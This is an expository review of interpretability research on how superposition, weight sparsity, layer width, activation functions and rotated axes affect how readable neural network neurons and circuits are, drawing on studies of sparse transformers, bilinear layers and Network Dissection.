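Most toy experiments use features that occur independently, whereas features in real data are often related. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained the original network on the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding very common ones such as prepositions. Each input recorded which of these words appeared in a passage. The network stored related words in overlapping directions, and the interference between them was often useful. For example, "December" contributed to the signal for "Christmas", which usually made the output more accurate because the two words tend to appear together.

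Interference of this kind doesn't require a nonlinearity. If a third feature always equals the sum of two others, two neurons can store all three, and a linear network can recover them perfectly. The finding that superposition requires both a ReLU and rare features therefore holds for independent features but not for all data.

Correlation between features also changes the effect of weight decay. Liu and colleagues used it to suppress superposition, but in the word experiments it encouraged the network to overlap related features, because this takes smaller weights. The two teams disagree partly because they measure superposition differently. Liu and colleagues count a feature as stored if the vector representing it is longer than 0.5. In the ideal linear solution for 10,000 words and 1,000 hidden dimensions, the average squared length is 0.1, or a length of about 0.32. By their count, a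 typical word would not be stored, even if the network could reproduce it well with the help of related words.

### From toy networks to language models

Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and *Understanding AI from the Inside* still describes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons are weak evidence for it because rotated features and accidents of initialization can also produce them. Interpretable features found by a sparse autoencoder are not conclusive either, since it can also find them in a layer without superposition. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) examines a further complication, which is that words can have several meanings. A neuron that responds to river banks and savings banks may seem to combine two concepts when it is only responding to the word "bank".

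Most of these networks only store features and read them back, whereas a language model has to compute new ones. Shi and colleagues describe a dispute over whether superposition also helps with computation. In the original experiment, a network with 50 hidden neurons had to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features. It beat a baseline that handled 50 of them perfectly and ignored the others, which suggested that the network was computing in superposition. A later team showed that the network's design had in effect added a small linear mixture of the features to the task, and that the advantage disappeared when they removed the mixture.

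A third team then changed only the loss. With the usual squared error, the network again handled half the features and dropped the rest. When the team instead raised errors to the fourth power, which penalises large errors more heavily, the network handled all 100 features imperfectly. Each feature used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served ten to twelve features. Whether neurons share computations can therefore depend on how the loss weighs errors, which is not usually listed as a possible cause of opacity.

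These experiments suggest how superposition could cause inference opacity, though none of them measured whether people could understand the networks. In the worked example, the first feature has a connection of −1 to the output for the second, although the two are unrelated. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call such connections interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, and consider them a central obstacle to explaining how a model works in general, as opposed to why it gave one particular output. Anyone who knows what the two features are can see that this connection is a side effect of sharing a neuron, so the tiny network is not opaque. But in a language model, nobody has a complete list of features, and a side effect can look the same as a connection that the model relies on.

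## Language models trained with fewer connections or wider layers

Side-effect connections are hard to pick out in an ordinary language model because nearly every possible connection exists. Researchers can reduce the problem by training a model in which most weights are zero. According to the post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, the method's main advantage is that it is a simple way to be sure that the parts of a network interact sparsely. Unlike in a toy network, researchers can't choose which features a language model learns, but they can control how many connections it has, how wide its layers are and how many of its neurons are active at once.

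The models in these experiments are transformers, the standard design for language models. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, and its layers read from the list and add to it. Each place in the list is called a channel. Some layers consist of ordinary neurons, which work on one token at a time. Attention layers move information between tokens. Each attention layer has several heads. A head computes a query for the current token and a key and a value for every token so far, and averages the values, giving the most weight to tokens whose keys best match the query.

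### How to force weights to zero

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained their models on Python code written by other language models. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. Each model started dense, and they usually lowered the number of weights they kept over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero at the end.

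Each of the 20 test tasks is a choice between two continuations of a piece of code. In one task, the right choice depends on whether a variable holds a set or a string, and in another, the model must close either one bracket or two. To find the circuit for a task, a pruning program gives every node (a neuron, or a channel that a layer reads or writes) an on-off switch. It adjusts the switches by gradient descent, with a penalty for every node it keeps, and looks for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer, so 0.15 corresponds to a probability of about 86%.

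The sixteenfold difference in circuit size between sparse and dense models comes from this procedure. Gao and colleagues also ran the reverse test, in which they disabled only the few nodes in a circuit, and performance on the task collapsed. The circuits are therefore both necessary and nearly sufficient for the tasks.

### A circuit that closes quotation marks

One of the circuits the researchers interpreted by hand closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. It has 12 nodes and 9 connections and works in two steps.

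1. In the first layer of neurons, one neuron is positive whenever the current token contains an opening quotation mark of either kind. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron as its key and the second as its value. Its query is always positive, so at the end of the string the head gives most weight to the opening mark and copies the value from there. A positive value makes the model predict a double mark, and a negative value makes it predict a single one.

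A reader can state the meaning of every part of this circuit, which circuit size alone would not guarantee. However, the circuit uses only 9 of the 41 connections between its four main components and the rest of the network. Only some of the nodes keep the same meaning across all the training data.

A circuit for counting brackets provided a stronger test because its explanation led to a surprising prediction. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a list inside another list. If so, the model should fail to close nested lists properly when they are long, because the extra tokens lower the average. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 100 give 0.02, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10. The complete model did make this mistake.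 Dense models of similar ability made it too, which suggests that they use a similar method.

### More weights but no more connections

When Gao and colleagues widened their sparse models without adding nonzero weights, the models had smaller circuits and predicted code better. This is the most important result on model size, because setting more weights to zero at a fixed width makes models more interpretable but less capable.

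Widening a layer without adding nonzero weights leaves each neuron with fewer connections, which helps explain why widening works. Suppose a layer has 1,000 inputs and 4,000 neurons, with 40,000 nonzero weights between them. Each neuron then has 10 connections on average. Doubling both the inputs and the neurons raises the total number of weights from 4 million to 16 million, but if only 40,000 are still nonzero, the average falls to 5 connections per neuron. The wider layer can do anything the narrower one could, since the extra neurons can go unused, but separate neurons can also serve separate functions.

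Circuits got smaller as the total number of weights increased, but larger as the number of nonzero weights increased. These two measures of model size are nearly equal in a dense model, so comparing dense models could not have separated their effects.

The number of nonzero weights seems closer to what people mean when they blame size for opacity, because a zero weight needs no explanation. A reader still needs to know where the nonzero weights are, but recording their positions takes little information. Gao and colleagues point out that the number of bits required is roughly proportional to the number of nonzero weights times the logarithm of the total number of weights. Recording the positions of a million nonzero weights takes about 8 million bits in a model with 100 million weights and about 11 million bits in a model with a billion, so a tenfold increase in total size adds only about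 40%.

Søgaard's claim that size is sufficient for opacity would therefore be more plausible if size meant the number of nonzero parameters. But the experiments show only that nonzero weights contribute to circuit size in small models, not that a large enough number of them always makes a model opaque.

### Other differences between sparse and dense models

Besides setting weights to zero, Gao and colleagues kept only the strongest quarter of activations at many points in the sparse models and set the rest to zero. This activation sparsity limits how many neurons are active on a given input, whereas weight sparsity limits how many connections exist. If the dense model had no such limit on activations, some of the sixteenfold gap could be due to inactive neurons rather than missing connections.

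An appendix largely separates the effects of the number of nonzero weights, the total number of weights and the share of active values by varying each while holding the other two fixed. Only increasing the total number of weights consistently improved the combination of ability and circuit size. Changing the number of nonzero weights improved one at the expense of the other. Some activation sparsity helped, but too much made the combination worse. The benefit of widening a model therefore doesn't depend on a change in activation sparsity.

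Weight sparsity and activation sparsity are still hard to separate completely, since models with fewer connections also developed sparser activity without being forced to. The two also interact, because a model with sparse weights could have more active neurons before their meanings became mixed. Longer training improved the models' predictions but generally made their circuits larger, so an experimenter comparing a briefly trained model with a thoroughly trained one could mistake an effect of training for an effect of design.

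In another appendix, Gao and colleagues replaced every node in a circuit with a switch that had only two values and measured how much performance fell. If it hardly falls, a reader needs to know only whether each node is on or off, not its exact strength. By this measure, models with more nonzero weights were generally easier to understand, the opposite of the result for circuit size. Perhaps a node with few neighbours has to carry more information in its strength. Widening the models at a fixed number of nonzero weights tended to improve both measures, although the results for switches were very noisy.

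### Whether the small circuits are real

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the main experiment with two-layer models trained on simple stories. The tasks included choosing "he" or "she" to match a name and ending a sentence with a full stop or a question mark. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on two of the three tasks. On the punctuation task, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

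But Drori also found that pruning can produce a circuit that doesn't reflect how the full model works. The clearest demonstration used a nonsensical task, in which "when leo went to the woods" should continue with "is" and the same sentence about Rita with "when". Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that performed this task with over 95% accuracy. Although the real pronoun task needed only about 10 nodes, a model that never learned the nonsensical rule should not contain a circuit for it.

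Another task used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first name. Drori pruned the model using only sentences with one male and one female name, for which "match the gender of the first name" and "choose the opposite gender to the second name" give the same answer. The full model was right on 89% of these sentences and on 81% of sentences where both names had the same gender, so it can't have been relying on the second rule. Of 100 pruning runs with different random seeds, 77 found a good enough circuit, but many of those circuits followed the second rule and got nearly every same-gender sentence wrong.

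Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed, not that weight-sparse training is. The criticism may apply less strongly to the original experiment, because Gao and colleagues froze disabled nodes at their average values, while Drori set them to zero, which gave smaller circuits. Drori accepts that using averages might have given more faithful circuits, though the circuits found that way had about 100 nodes even for the pronoun task. The successful prediction about long lists is also good evidence that at least one of the original circuits was real.

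The flaw could still affect the result about width. A wider model gives the pruning program more nodes, and so more chances to assemble a small circuit by accident. Researchers could check this by looking for nonsensical circuits in models of different widths. If those circuits also shrink as the models widen, some of the apparent gain in interpretability comes from the pruning search.

### One weight at a time

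*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) uses no pruning and tests whether a short description can predict when a single weight matters.

The researchers set one nonzero weight to zero, run the model on a body of text and record where its predictions change most. A language model reads those passages and writes up to 100 candidate rules as short Python functions, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*". To score a rule, the researchers restore the weight only where the rule holds, then only where it doesn't. For example, if removing the weight everywhere raises the loss by 10 units and restoring it where the rule holds leaves a rise of 1, the rule recovers 90% of the effect. If restoring it everywhere else leaves a rise of 9.5, the opposite rule recovers 5%. The score is the smaller of 0.90 and 1 − 0.05, which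 is 0.90.

A weight passes if its best rule scores at least 0.75 and holds at no more than half of the positions in the text. Without the second condition, a rule that always held would recover the whole effect while explaining nothing. Under that limit, a rule that held at random positions would score at most about 0.5.

The table gives the percentage of sampled nonzero weights that passed. The strictest version of the test uses ten new samples of text and counts a weight as passing only if its average score is high and clearly not due to chance.

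| Model | Text used to write the rule | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao's sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Comparing the top and bottom rows reveals little about the cause because the models differ in many ways. For example, Gao's model was trained on Python code, which follows strict rules, while Pythia-70m was trained on a broad mixture of text. Drori's two models are a better comparison because they were trained on the same stories and have the same number of layers. On the strictest test, the share of weights that passed was more than six times as high in the sparse model as in the other.

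The two models may differ in more than sparsity, however. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim describe them as having the same architecture, but Drori lists only one dense model, with 128 channels and 1.4 million weights. The listed sparse model in which about 98% of the weights are zero has 1,024 channels and about 0.5 million nonzero weights. If these are the two in the comparison, the sparse model is eight times as wide and has about a third as many nonzero weights. In that case, the result supports wide, sparsely connected models over narrow, dense ones, but it doesn't show whether zeros would help without the extra width. Drori also trained the sparse models alongside a dense one, with an extra objective that linked the two, but expects this made little difference.

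Another possible explanation is that each weight has a larger effect in a sparse model. Removing a single weight from a dense model usually has a tiny effect that is hard to describe reliably. About a quarter of the sparse models' most influential weights passed the strictest test, and the dense models had hardly any weights that influential. This can't be the whole explanation, because the sparse models still did better when Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim compared weights with effects of similar size.

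The rates depend heavily on the kind of rule allowed. One weight in Gao's quotation-mark circuit scored −0.98 when rules could mention only the current token, since a quotation mark alone doesn't show whether it opens or closes a string. The same weight scored 0.83 when rules could also refer to the previous eight tokens. More expressive rules might explain more weights in all the models. Using a different language model to write the rules also changed the rates by up to about 30 percentage points, but never changed the order of the four models.

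Even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights failed the strictest test. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that zero weights are trivial to interpret, so the great majority of parameters have an explanation. By that count, a model with 99% zeros is at least 99% interpretable even if none of its nonzero weights have been explained. The share of nonzero weights that can be explained is more informative. A rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes to the computation.

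### Wider layers in chess models

The sparse models were also wide. Other experiments widen the layers of densely connected models, which adds nonzero weights as well as neurons. In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) trained eight-layer transformers on written records of chess games. Chess is useful because the researchers know where every piece is throughout a game, even though the model sees only the moves.

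For each property of the board, the researchers found the neuron that best indicated it and gave that neuron an F1 score from 0 to 1. The score is high only if the neuron is active in most positions with the property and in few without it. A model's coverage is the average of these scores over all the properties. In one set of models, the researchers kept the number of channels at 512 and varied the number of neurons per layer from 1,024 to 8,192. In another, they increased channels and neurons together. Coverage rose in both sets, but adding only neurons improved it more for the same increase in model size. With 8,192 neurons per layer, coverage reached 0.53. A model with 2,048 neurons per layer and a sparse autoencoder had a similar total number of parameters but scored 0.45.

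Coverage favours wide layers because it takes the best neuron for each property. The best match would tend to improve with more neurons to choose from, even if the typical neuron were no clearer. Wider models also usually predict moves better, so they may represent the board more accurately. The experiment shows that wide layers contain some clearer neurons, but not that a randomly chosen neuron is easier to understand.

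Limiting the number of active neurons usually raised coverage too, though the strictest limits weren't always the best. It helped more in larger models, which suggests that width and activation sparsity interact. In one comparison, however, replacing a dense model's usual activation function with ReLU, which makes activity sparser, lowered coverage from 0.356 to 0.312.

Yang and colleagues also compared dense models with mixtures of experts, in which a layer contains several groups of neurons and only some of the groups process each token. This gives size a third meaning, the number of parameters in use at one time. A dense model with 4,096 neurons per layer had a coverage of 0.356. A standard mixture with 16,384 neurons, which used 4,096 of them for each token, had a coverage of 0.424 and almost the same loss. But three other mixtures with the same number of parameters in use scored between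 0.283 and 0.323, so models with extra parameters that are idle most of the time don't always have clearer neurons.

### Width and activity varied separately

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) come closest to a factorial experiment in *Sparse Transformer*. They trained 35 five-layer models on short children's stories, combining seven widths with five limits on the number of active neurons per layer (8, 16, 32, 64 or no limit). They used the same random seed and data order for all the models.

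One way to measure clarity is to score machine-written descriptions of 100 neurons picked at random from a model. The score is how accurately a language model can use a description to judge which of 20 new passages would activate the neuron. Guessing would be right half the time. Because the neurons are picked at random instead of for being the best, wide layers have no automatic advantage.

| Neurons per layer | Limit on active neurons | Accuracy |
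|---|---|---|
| 256 | None | 56.5% |
| 1,024 | None | 60.5% |
| 8,192 | None | 66.7% |
| 8,192 | 8 | 86.6% |

The last two models have the same width, number of weights and training data, so apart from chance variation in training, only the limit on active neurons can account for the difference of about 20 points. The limit makes the model worse at predicting text, but its higher score can't be due to its having learned less, because the 1,024-neuron model has about the same loss and scored 26 points lower.

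Width by itself had a smaller effect, about 10 points for 32 times as many neurons. The widest unrestricted model still had somewhat clearer neurons than the narrowest, even though it had far more nonzero weights. In Gao and colleagues' sparse models, adding nonzero weights at a fixed width made circuits larger. These findings are compatible because a layer with more neurons can give more features their own neurons, while additional connections create more links between neurons for a reader to follow. Widening a dense layer adds both neurons and connections, so it could make neurons clearer and circuits larger at the same time.

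The table lacks a narrow model with a strict limit on active neurons. Without that model's score, nobody can tell whether the limit would help as much in a narrow layer or works only in a wide one. Korznikov and colleagues have released all 35 models, so other researchers could train the missing one and compare it with the rest, though they would still have only one training run for each design.

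Korznikov and colleagues also trained a dense layer to imitate one of the sparse model's layers. Each neuron in the dense copy mixed about 150 of the original neurons. Because the two layers compute nearly the same function, this is unusually direct evidence that the task doesn't explain the mixing in the copy.

### Costs and limits of scale

Much of the extra computation that weight-sparse models need for training and use is due to the hardware. AI chips are fast because they multiply large solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't form such blocks. On Nvidia's H100, the circuits that multiply blocks can do about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the general-purpose circuits. Gao and colleagues expect improvements but think weight-sparse models will never be as efficient as dense ones, even on specially designed chips. They doubt that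 these models will ever match the most capable systems, and hope instead to build a series of them up to the level of GPT-3, a model from 2020.

Nobody has yet kept the circuits clear in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still described this as a challenge in November 2026. Kimi K3 has roughly 100,000 times as many parameters. The successes so far involve simple choices in code and children's stories. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, in which case even a sparse model would need enormous circuits.

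Limiting the number of active neurons seems to reduce ability much less. In the formula Korznikov and colleagues fitted to their 35 models, loss is proportional to width^(−0.038) × active neurons^(−0.015). By this formula, a model with 8 active neurons instead of 64 needs layers only about 2.3 times as wide to reach the same loss. The estimate comes from small models trained on children's stories, so it may not hold at larger scales.

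Some researchers start from an existing dense model. In a preliminary experiment, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with maps that translate its internal activity into that of a dense model. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, and the dense model became much more likely to produce the other type. *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that extra training on finished models of up to 7 billion parameters removed about 99.6% of the links through which attention connects tokens, without raising the loss. Removing these links makes it easier to trace which tokens affect which, but it doesn't give the neurons clearer meanings.

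Ordinary neurons may also be more useful for describing circuits than researchers often assume. Researchers often use sparse autoencoders because they expect circuits made of raw neurons to be unmanageably large. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that neurons in ordinary language models describe the computation about as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do. Their comparison doesn't include weight-sparse models, so it doesn't change the sixteenfold gap, but it suggests that dense models are a better starting point than their polysemantic neurons would imply.

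## Networks with a different nonlinearity or rotated axes

The sparse and wide language models still had nonlinear activation functions. One removal test for nonlinearity is to train a network without any. People would understand that network better, but it would also be able to do much less.

### Why linear layers collapse into one

A linear layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights called a matrix. Suppose a network has two such layers, each with two neurons and no biases. With semicolons between the rows, the matrices are

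W₁ = [1, 2; 0, 1] and W₂ = [1, 0; 3, 1].

The first layer turns an input of (1, 1) into (1 + 2, 1) = (3, 1), and the second turns that into (3, 3 × 3 + 1) = (3, 10). Multiplying the two matrices gives a single matrix,

W₂W₁ = [1, 2; 3, 7],

which turns (1, 1) into (3, 10) in one step and agrees with the two layers on every other input. A thousand linear layers would collapse in the same way, so a reader could replace the whole network with one table.

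A ReLU after the first layer prevents this. An input of (−1, 1) becomes (1, 1) and then (1, 4), as before. But (1, −1) becomes (−1, −1), which the ReLU turns into (0, 0), so the output is (0, 0). A single matrix that maps (−1, 1) to (1, 4) would have to map (1, −1) to (−1, −4), because a matrix always gives opposite outputs for opposite inputs.

If a network becomes easier to understand when every nonlinearity is removed, the reason could therefore be that it is doing a simpler job. Søgaard's argument that nonlinearity is harmless is also weak, because it relies on models so small that they are easy to understand anyway. Some experiments have made milder changes that leave a network about as capable as before.

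### An activation function that favours single neurons

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, designed an activation function to encourage neurons with one meaning. It is called SoLU and works on all the values in a layer at once:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x).

Softmax raises e to the power of each value and divides by the total, which gives positive shares that add up to 1. When each value is multiplied by its share, large values suppress small ones, so (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes about (1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02). A signal in one neuron, (4, 0, 0, 0), keeps most of its strength and becomes about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), while a signal of the same length spread over four neurons, (2, 2, 2, 2), shrinks to (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Training should therefore tend to put important features in single neurons.

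With SoLU alone, language models performed like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller. Adding layer normalization, which shifts and rescales a list of values to a standard average and spread, removed this loss in performance. These models, which had up to 64 layers and 50 billion parameters, performed like ordinary models whose size was within about 5% of theirs.

Some of the researchers then examined 60 random neurons from each model without knowing which model each neuron came from. For each neuron, they spent a minute or two reading about 20 passages that strongly activated it, and marked it interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, about 35% of neurons were interpretable in the ordinary models and about 60% in the SoLU models. At 64 layers, the shares were 33% and 42%, a difference of about five neurons that could be due to chance.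 A 16-layer model with the extra normalization but without SoLU scored about halfway between the ordinary model and the SoLU model, so SoLU accounts for only part of the gain.

Elhage and colleagues warned that SoLU might be hiding other features. When no neuron is strongly active, layer normalization can amplify the weak, spread-out signals that SoLU has suppressed. To check this, one researcher sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". Unrelated examples were much more common after normalization than before it, especially among weak activations, though the researcher knew which examples came from before normalization and which from after.

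The algebra suggests a similar worry, that how clear the neurons seem depends partly on whether researchers look at them before or after normalization. Normalization cancels any factor common to all the neurons, including the total that softmax divides by. A network that used x × eˣ instead of SoLU would therefore behave identically after normalization, but its activity before normalization would look different.

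The test also examined only strong activations, the ones SoLU is designed to make easier to interpret. In a note added later, Elhage and colleagues wrote that the measure was probably not a good guide for experiments on network design. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim still describe SoLU as increasing the share of neurons that respond to a single concept. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that SoLU makes more neurons look interpretable when they are strongly active.

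### Layers that multiply instead of bending

Many current language models use gated layers, in which each neuron multiplies two weighted sums of the inputs after passing one of them through an activation function. A bilinear layer leaves out the activation function but is still nonlinear because of the multiplication. If there are no biases, doubling the inputs quadruples the output. Each output is a weighted sum of products of pairs of inputs, so a table can list exactly how much each pair contributes.

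Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, used a standard technique called eigendecomposition to simplify such tables. It rewrites an output as a sum of squares, each based on one pattern in the inputs (an eigenvector) and multiplied by a number that shows how strongly the pattern counts for or against the output. For the product of two inputs,

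x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)².

If only the first input is 1, the two terms are ¼ and −¼, which cancel. If both are 1, the first term is 1 and the second is 0. The layer therefore responds only when both inputs are present.

Pearce and colleagues found a similar arrangement in a six-layer model trained on children's stories. After a word such as "not", one layer reverses the sentiment of the word the model is about to predict. The inputs for sentiment and negation have a strong effect together but almost none separately. One large positive and one large negative term account for much of the behaviour, and an approximation using only these two terms has a correlation of 0.66 with the actual activity. The researchers chose this circuit as a good example, so it may not be typical.

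They also read patterns directly from the weights of image classifiers with one bilinear layer. For the handwritten digit 5, the two most important patterns were the horizontal top stroke in slightly different positions, and the next two were the bottom curve. In networks trained without added noise, some patterns centered on stray pixels near the edge of the image, showing that the networks had learned accidental features of the training data.

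In a more demanding test, Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network to give one label to images that resembled a particular "1" or its negative, and another label to everything else. The most important pattern in the weights was that "1", so they could recover the rule without looking at any data. An earlier team had worked out the same rule from a conventional network, but needed several methods, the original dataset and a hint. Pearce and colleagues trained a new network because their method doesn't work on the conventional one.

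In a language model with about 30 million parameters, the bilinear version performed slightly worse than a standard gated version trained on the same amount of data, with a final loss of 1.337 compared with 1.321. The gated version needed about 6% less data to match the bilinear one. With equal training time, the losses were nearly the same, at 1.337 for the bilinear version and 1.336 for the gated one.

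Pearce and colleagues also converted a trained model with 1.1 billion parameters by gradually making its activation function linear during further training. Its loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy given the same further training without the change, and the gap was still shrinking. This is close to an ideal removal test for one type of nonlinearity, but the researchers reported only the loss, not whether the converted model was easier to understand.

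More generally, the researchers never scored matched bilinear and conventional networks on the same measure of interpretability. They showed that bilinear layers allow an exact analysis that conventional layers don't, but not how much more people understand as a result. The analysis also covers only one layer at a time. Two stacked bilinear layers can multiply up to four inputs together, and six can multiply up to 64, so the tables soon become unmanageable. In deeper models, the researchers needed sparse autoencoders to find outputs worth explaining. Language models also contain other nonlinear parts, such as attention.

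*Sparsely gated tiny linear experts* (Schug, 2026) suggests that some designs may not need an activation function. Its layers combine a large pool of linear neurons with a small gating network that selects and weights a few of them for each token. Once the gating network has set the weights, the rest of the layer is a single matrix. Because the weights also depend on the input, the whole layer multiplies one function of the input by another, much as a bilinear layer does. In models with 1.2 billion parameters, the linear version had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 18.2. Adding any of three common activation functions raised it to between 20.6 and 21.1.

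Schug then examined which neurons a small model selected for different words. The groups of neurons for different names were similar to each other, as were those for different punctuation marks, and the group for "dog" resembled those for other animals. But the words whose groups were most similar to the one for "wore" had no obvious connection with it. Schug didn't repeat this analysis on the versions with activation functions, so the experiment shows that removing these functions can improve accuracy, but not that it makes a model easier to understand.

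### Single neurons and random directions

In a two-neuron layer, a direction halfway between the neurons' axes combines both neurons and might have a clearer meaning than either one alone.

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) compared single neurons with random mixtures of all the neurons in a layer. The researchers used networks trained on handwritten digits and on photographs, and collected the images that produced the strongest response from each neuron or mixture. The images for a random mixture had as much in common as those for a single neuron. For example, one neuron responded to digits with a rounded lower stroke, and one random mixture to digits with a loop at the lower left. The researchers concluded that a layer's activity as a whole carries the meaning, not its individual neurons.

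If they were right, studying neurons one at a time would be no better than studying random mixtures of them. But they judged similarity by eye and looked only at the strongest responses, so they could have missed a difference in how reliably neurons and mixtures tracked a concept.

### Rotating a trained layer

Four years later, Bau, Zhou and colleagues tested the claim with an automatic measure in *Network Dissection* (2017). They assembled images labelled, mostly pixel by pixel, with 1,197 concepts such as lamps, grass and the colour red. In an image network, the same neuron scans every part of a picture, so its activity can be drawn as a map. The researchers marked the places where a neuron's activity was in its top 0.5% and compared them with the places that contained each concept. The score was the area of overlap divided by the total area covered by either. If a neuron marks 1,000 pixels,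 lamps cover 3,000 and 400 pixels are in both, the score is 400/3,600, or about 0.11. A neuron counted as a detector for its best-matching concept if the score was above 0.04.

They then randomly rotated the 256 neurons in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an image network they had trained to recognise places. Each new axis was a mixture of the old ones. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%.

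Rotation loses no information. Suppose a lamp produces activity of (3, 0) in two neurons and the next layer has weights of 2 and 1, which gives a sum of 6. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees changes the activity to about (2.12, 2.12). Rotating the weights the same way gives about (0.71, 2.12), and the sum is still 0.71 × 2.12 + 2.12 × 2.12 ≈ 6. In general, a network can undo the rotation before the next layer and give exactly the same output for every image.

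The rotation test therefore meets nearly all the requirements of Mill's method of difference. The two versions differ only in which directions count as neurons. They come from the same training run and compute the same function, so differences in training data, accuracy or chance variation between runs can't explain the result.

Bau and colleagues also rotated the layer by smaller amounts, and the number of detectors fell further as the rotation increased. This applies Mill's method of concomitant variation to the same network. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, repeated the full rotation ten times on two versions of AlexNet, one trained on places and one on objects, and found a significant drop in the number of detectors in both. To check whether a network could learn from rotated activity, they retrained the later layers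 from scratch. Accuracy reached 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without it.

The queries about inputs in the complexity proofs have the same answers for both versions, but one had five times as many concept detectors as the other. So how easily people can read a network's neurons depends on more than the function it computes.

It is less clear whether rotation makes a network opaque. An expert who knew the rotation could reverse it, and one who didn't could still search for more meaningful directions. The test shows that unhelpful axes make individual neurons harder to interpret, which may be only a small part of inference opacity.

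The measure also sets a low threshold for counting a neuron as a detector. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) points out that a match of 4% is weak, and that only a small fraction of neurons reached it even in the network that did best. A match also doesn't show that the network uses the neuron to recognise the concept. These objections cast doubt on the detectors' labels, but they don't explain why rotation removed so many detectors.

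The result is compatible with what Szegedy and colleagues saw. Zhou and colleagues found a mixture of neurons whose strongest responses were consistently to heads, but it matched heads less well across the whole dataset than a single neuron did. Looking only at the strongest responses can therefore make a random direction seem as meaningful as a neuron. Some random directions also do match concepts, since a fifth of the detectors survived rotation.

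### Dropout, batch normalization and width

Bau and colleagues also trained variants of AlexNet to see which choices affect the number of detectors. Three repeats with different random starting weights produced similar numbers, which gives some idea of how much the number varies by chance.

Dropout switches off randomly chosen neurons at each training step. Without it, the network had fewer detectors for objects but more for textures, and its accuracy was 49.2% instead of about 50.0%. Batch normalization rescales each neuron's activity to a standard average and spread over a batch of examples. It raised accuracy to 50.5% but substantially reduced the number of detectors.

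Bau and colleagues suggest that batch normalization makes it easier for features to rotate away from the neuron axes during training. They didn't test this explanation, and unlike a deliberate rotation, batch normalization can also change what the network learns. Still, the comparison shows that a common training technique can make neurons less readable without reducing the network's accuracy.

To test width, they increased the last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 neurons. They also replaced the fully connected layers that normally follow with a step that averages each neuron's activity over the image, so width was not the only change. The new layer had detectors for many more concepts, while accuracy fell by about half a percentage point. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048 neurons, added few new concepts.

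Zhou and colleagues later tripled the width of nearly all the convolutional layers and found more detectors in them too. Counting concepts favours wide layers, as coverage did in the chess models. The levelling off suggests that this advantage has a limit, either because the network can't separate any more concepts or because more concepts wouldn't help it recognise places.

### Why neurons are special directions

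The activation function may explain the rotation result. ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the activity before applying ReLU changes the output, even if the rotation is undone afterward. For example, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). But if (1, −1) is first rotated by 45 degrees to about (1.41, 0), ReLU leaves it unchanged, and rotating it back gives (1, −1) again. Between purely linear steps, as in the first toy networks, no set of axes is special.

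Axes that the network's design singles out in this way are called a privileged basis. Features don't have to align with these axes, and superposition works against alignment, but the activation function encourages it. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) supports this with experiments on networks whose activation functions were designed to single out other directions. Activity in these networks clustered around those directions instead of the neuron axes.

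An activation function can make a network harder to read by preventing a reader from collapsing its layers into one matrix, but it can also make the network easier to read because individual neurons are more likely to have a meaning. A reader doesn't need meaningful neurons to understand a linear network, because they can read its single matrix directly. A network with some other nonlinearity but no special axes might be harder to read than either of these networks.

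Recent work on language models broadly fits this account. In a transformer, the activation function acts on the neurons, and a matrix then mixes their activity to produce the layer's output. Arora and colleagues looked for circuits in Llama 3.1 8B that choose the right verb form, as in "the parents are", and found that circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output channels. They attribute this to the activation function, but the comparison is less controlled than rotating the axes, because the layer has more neurons than output channels.

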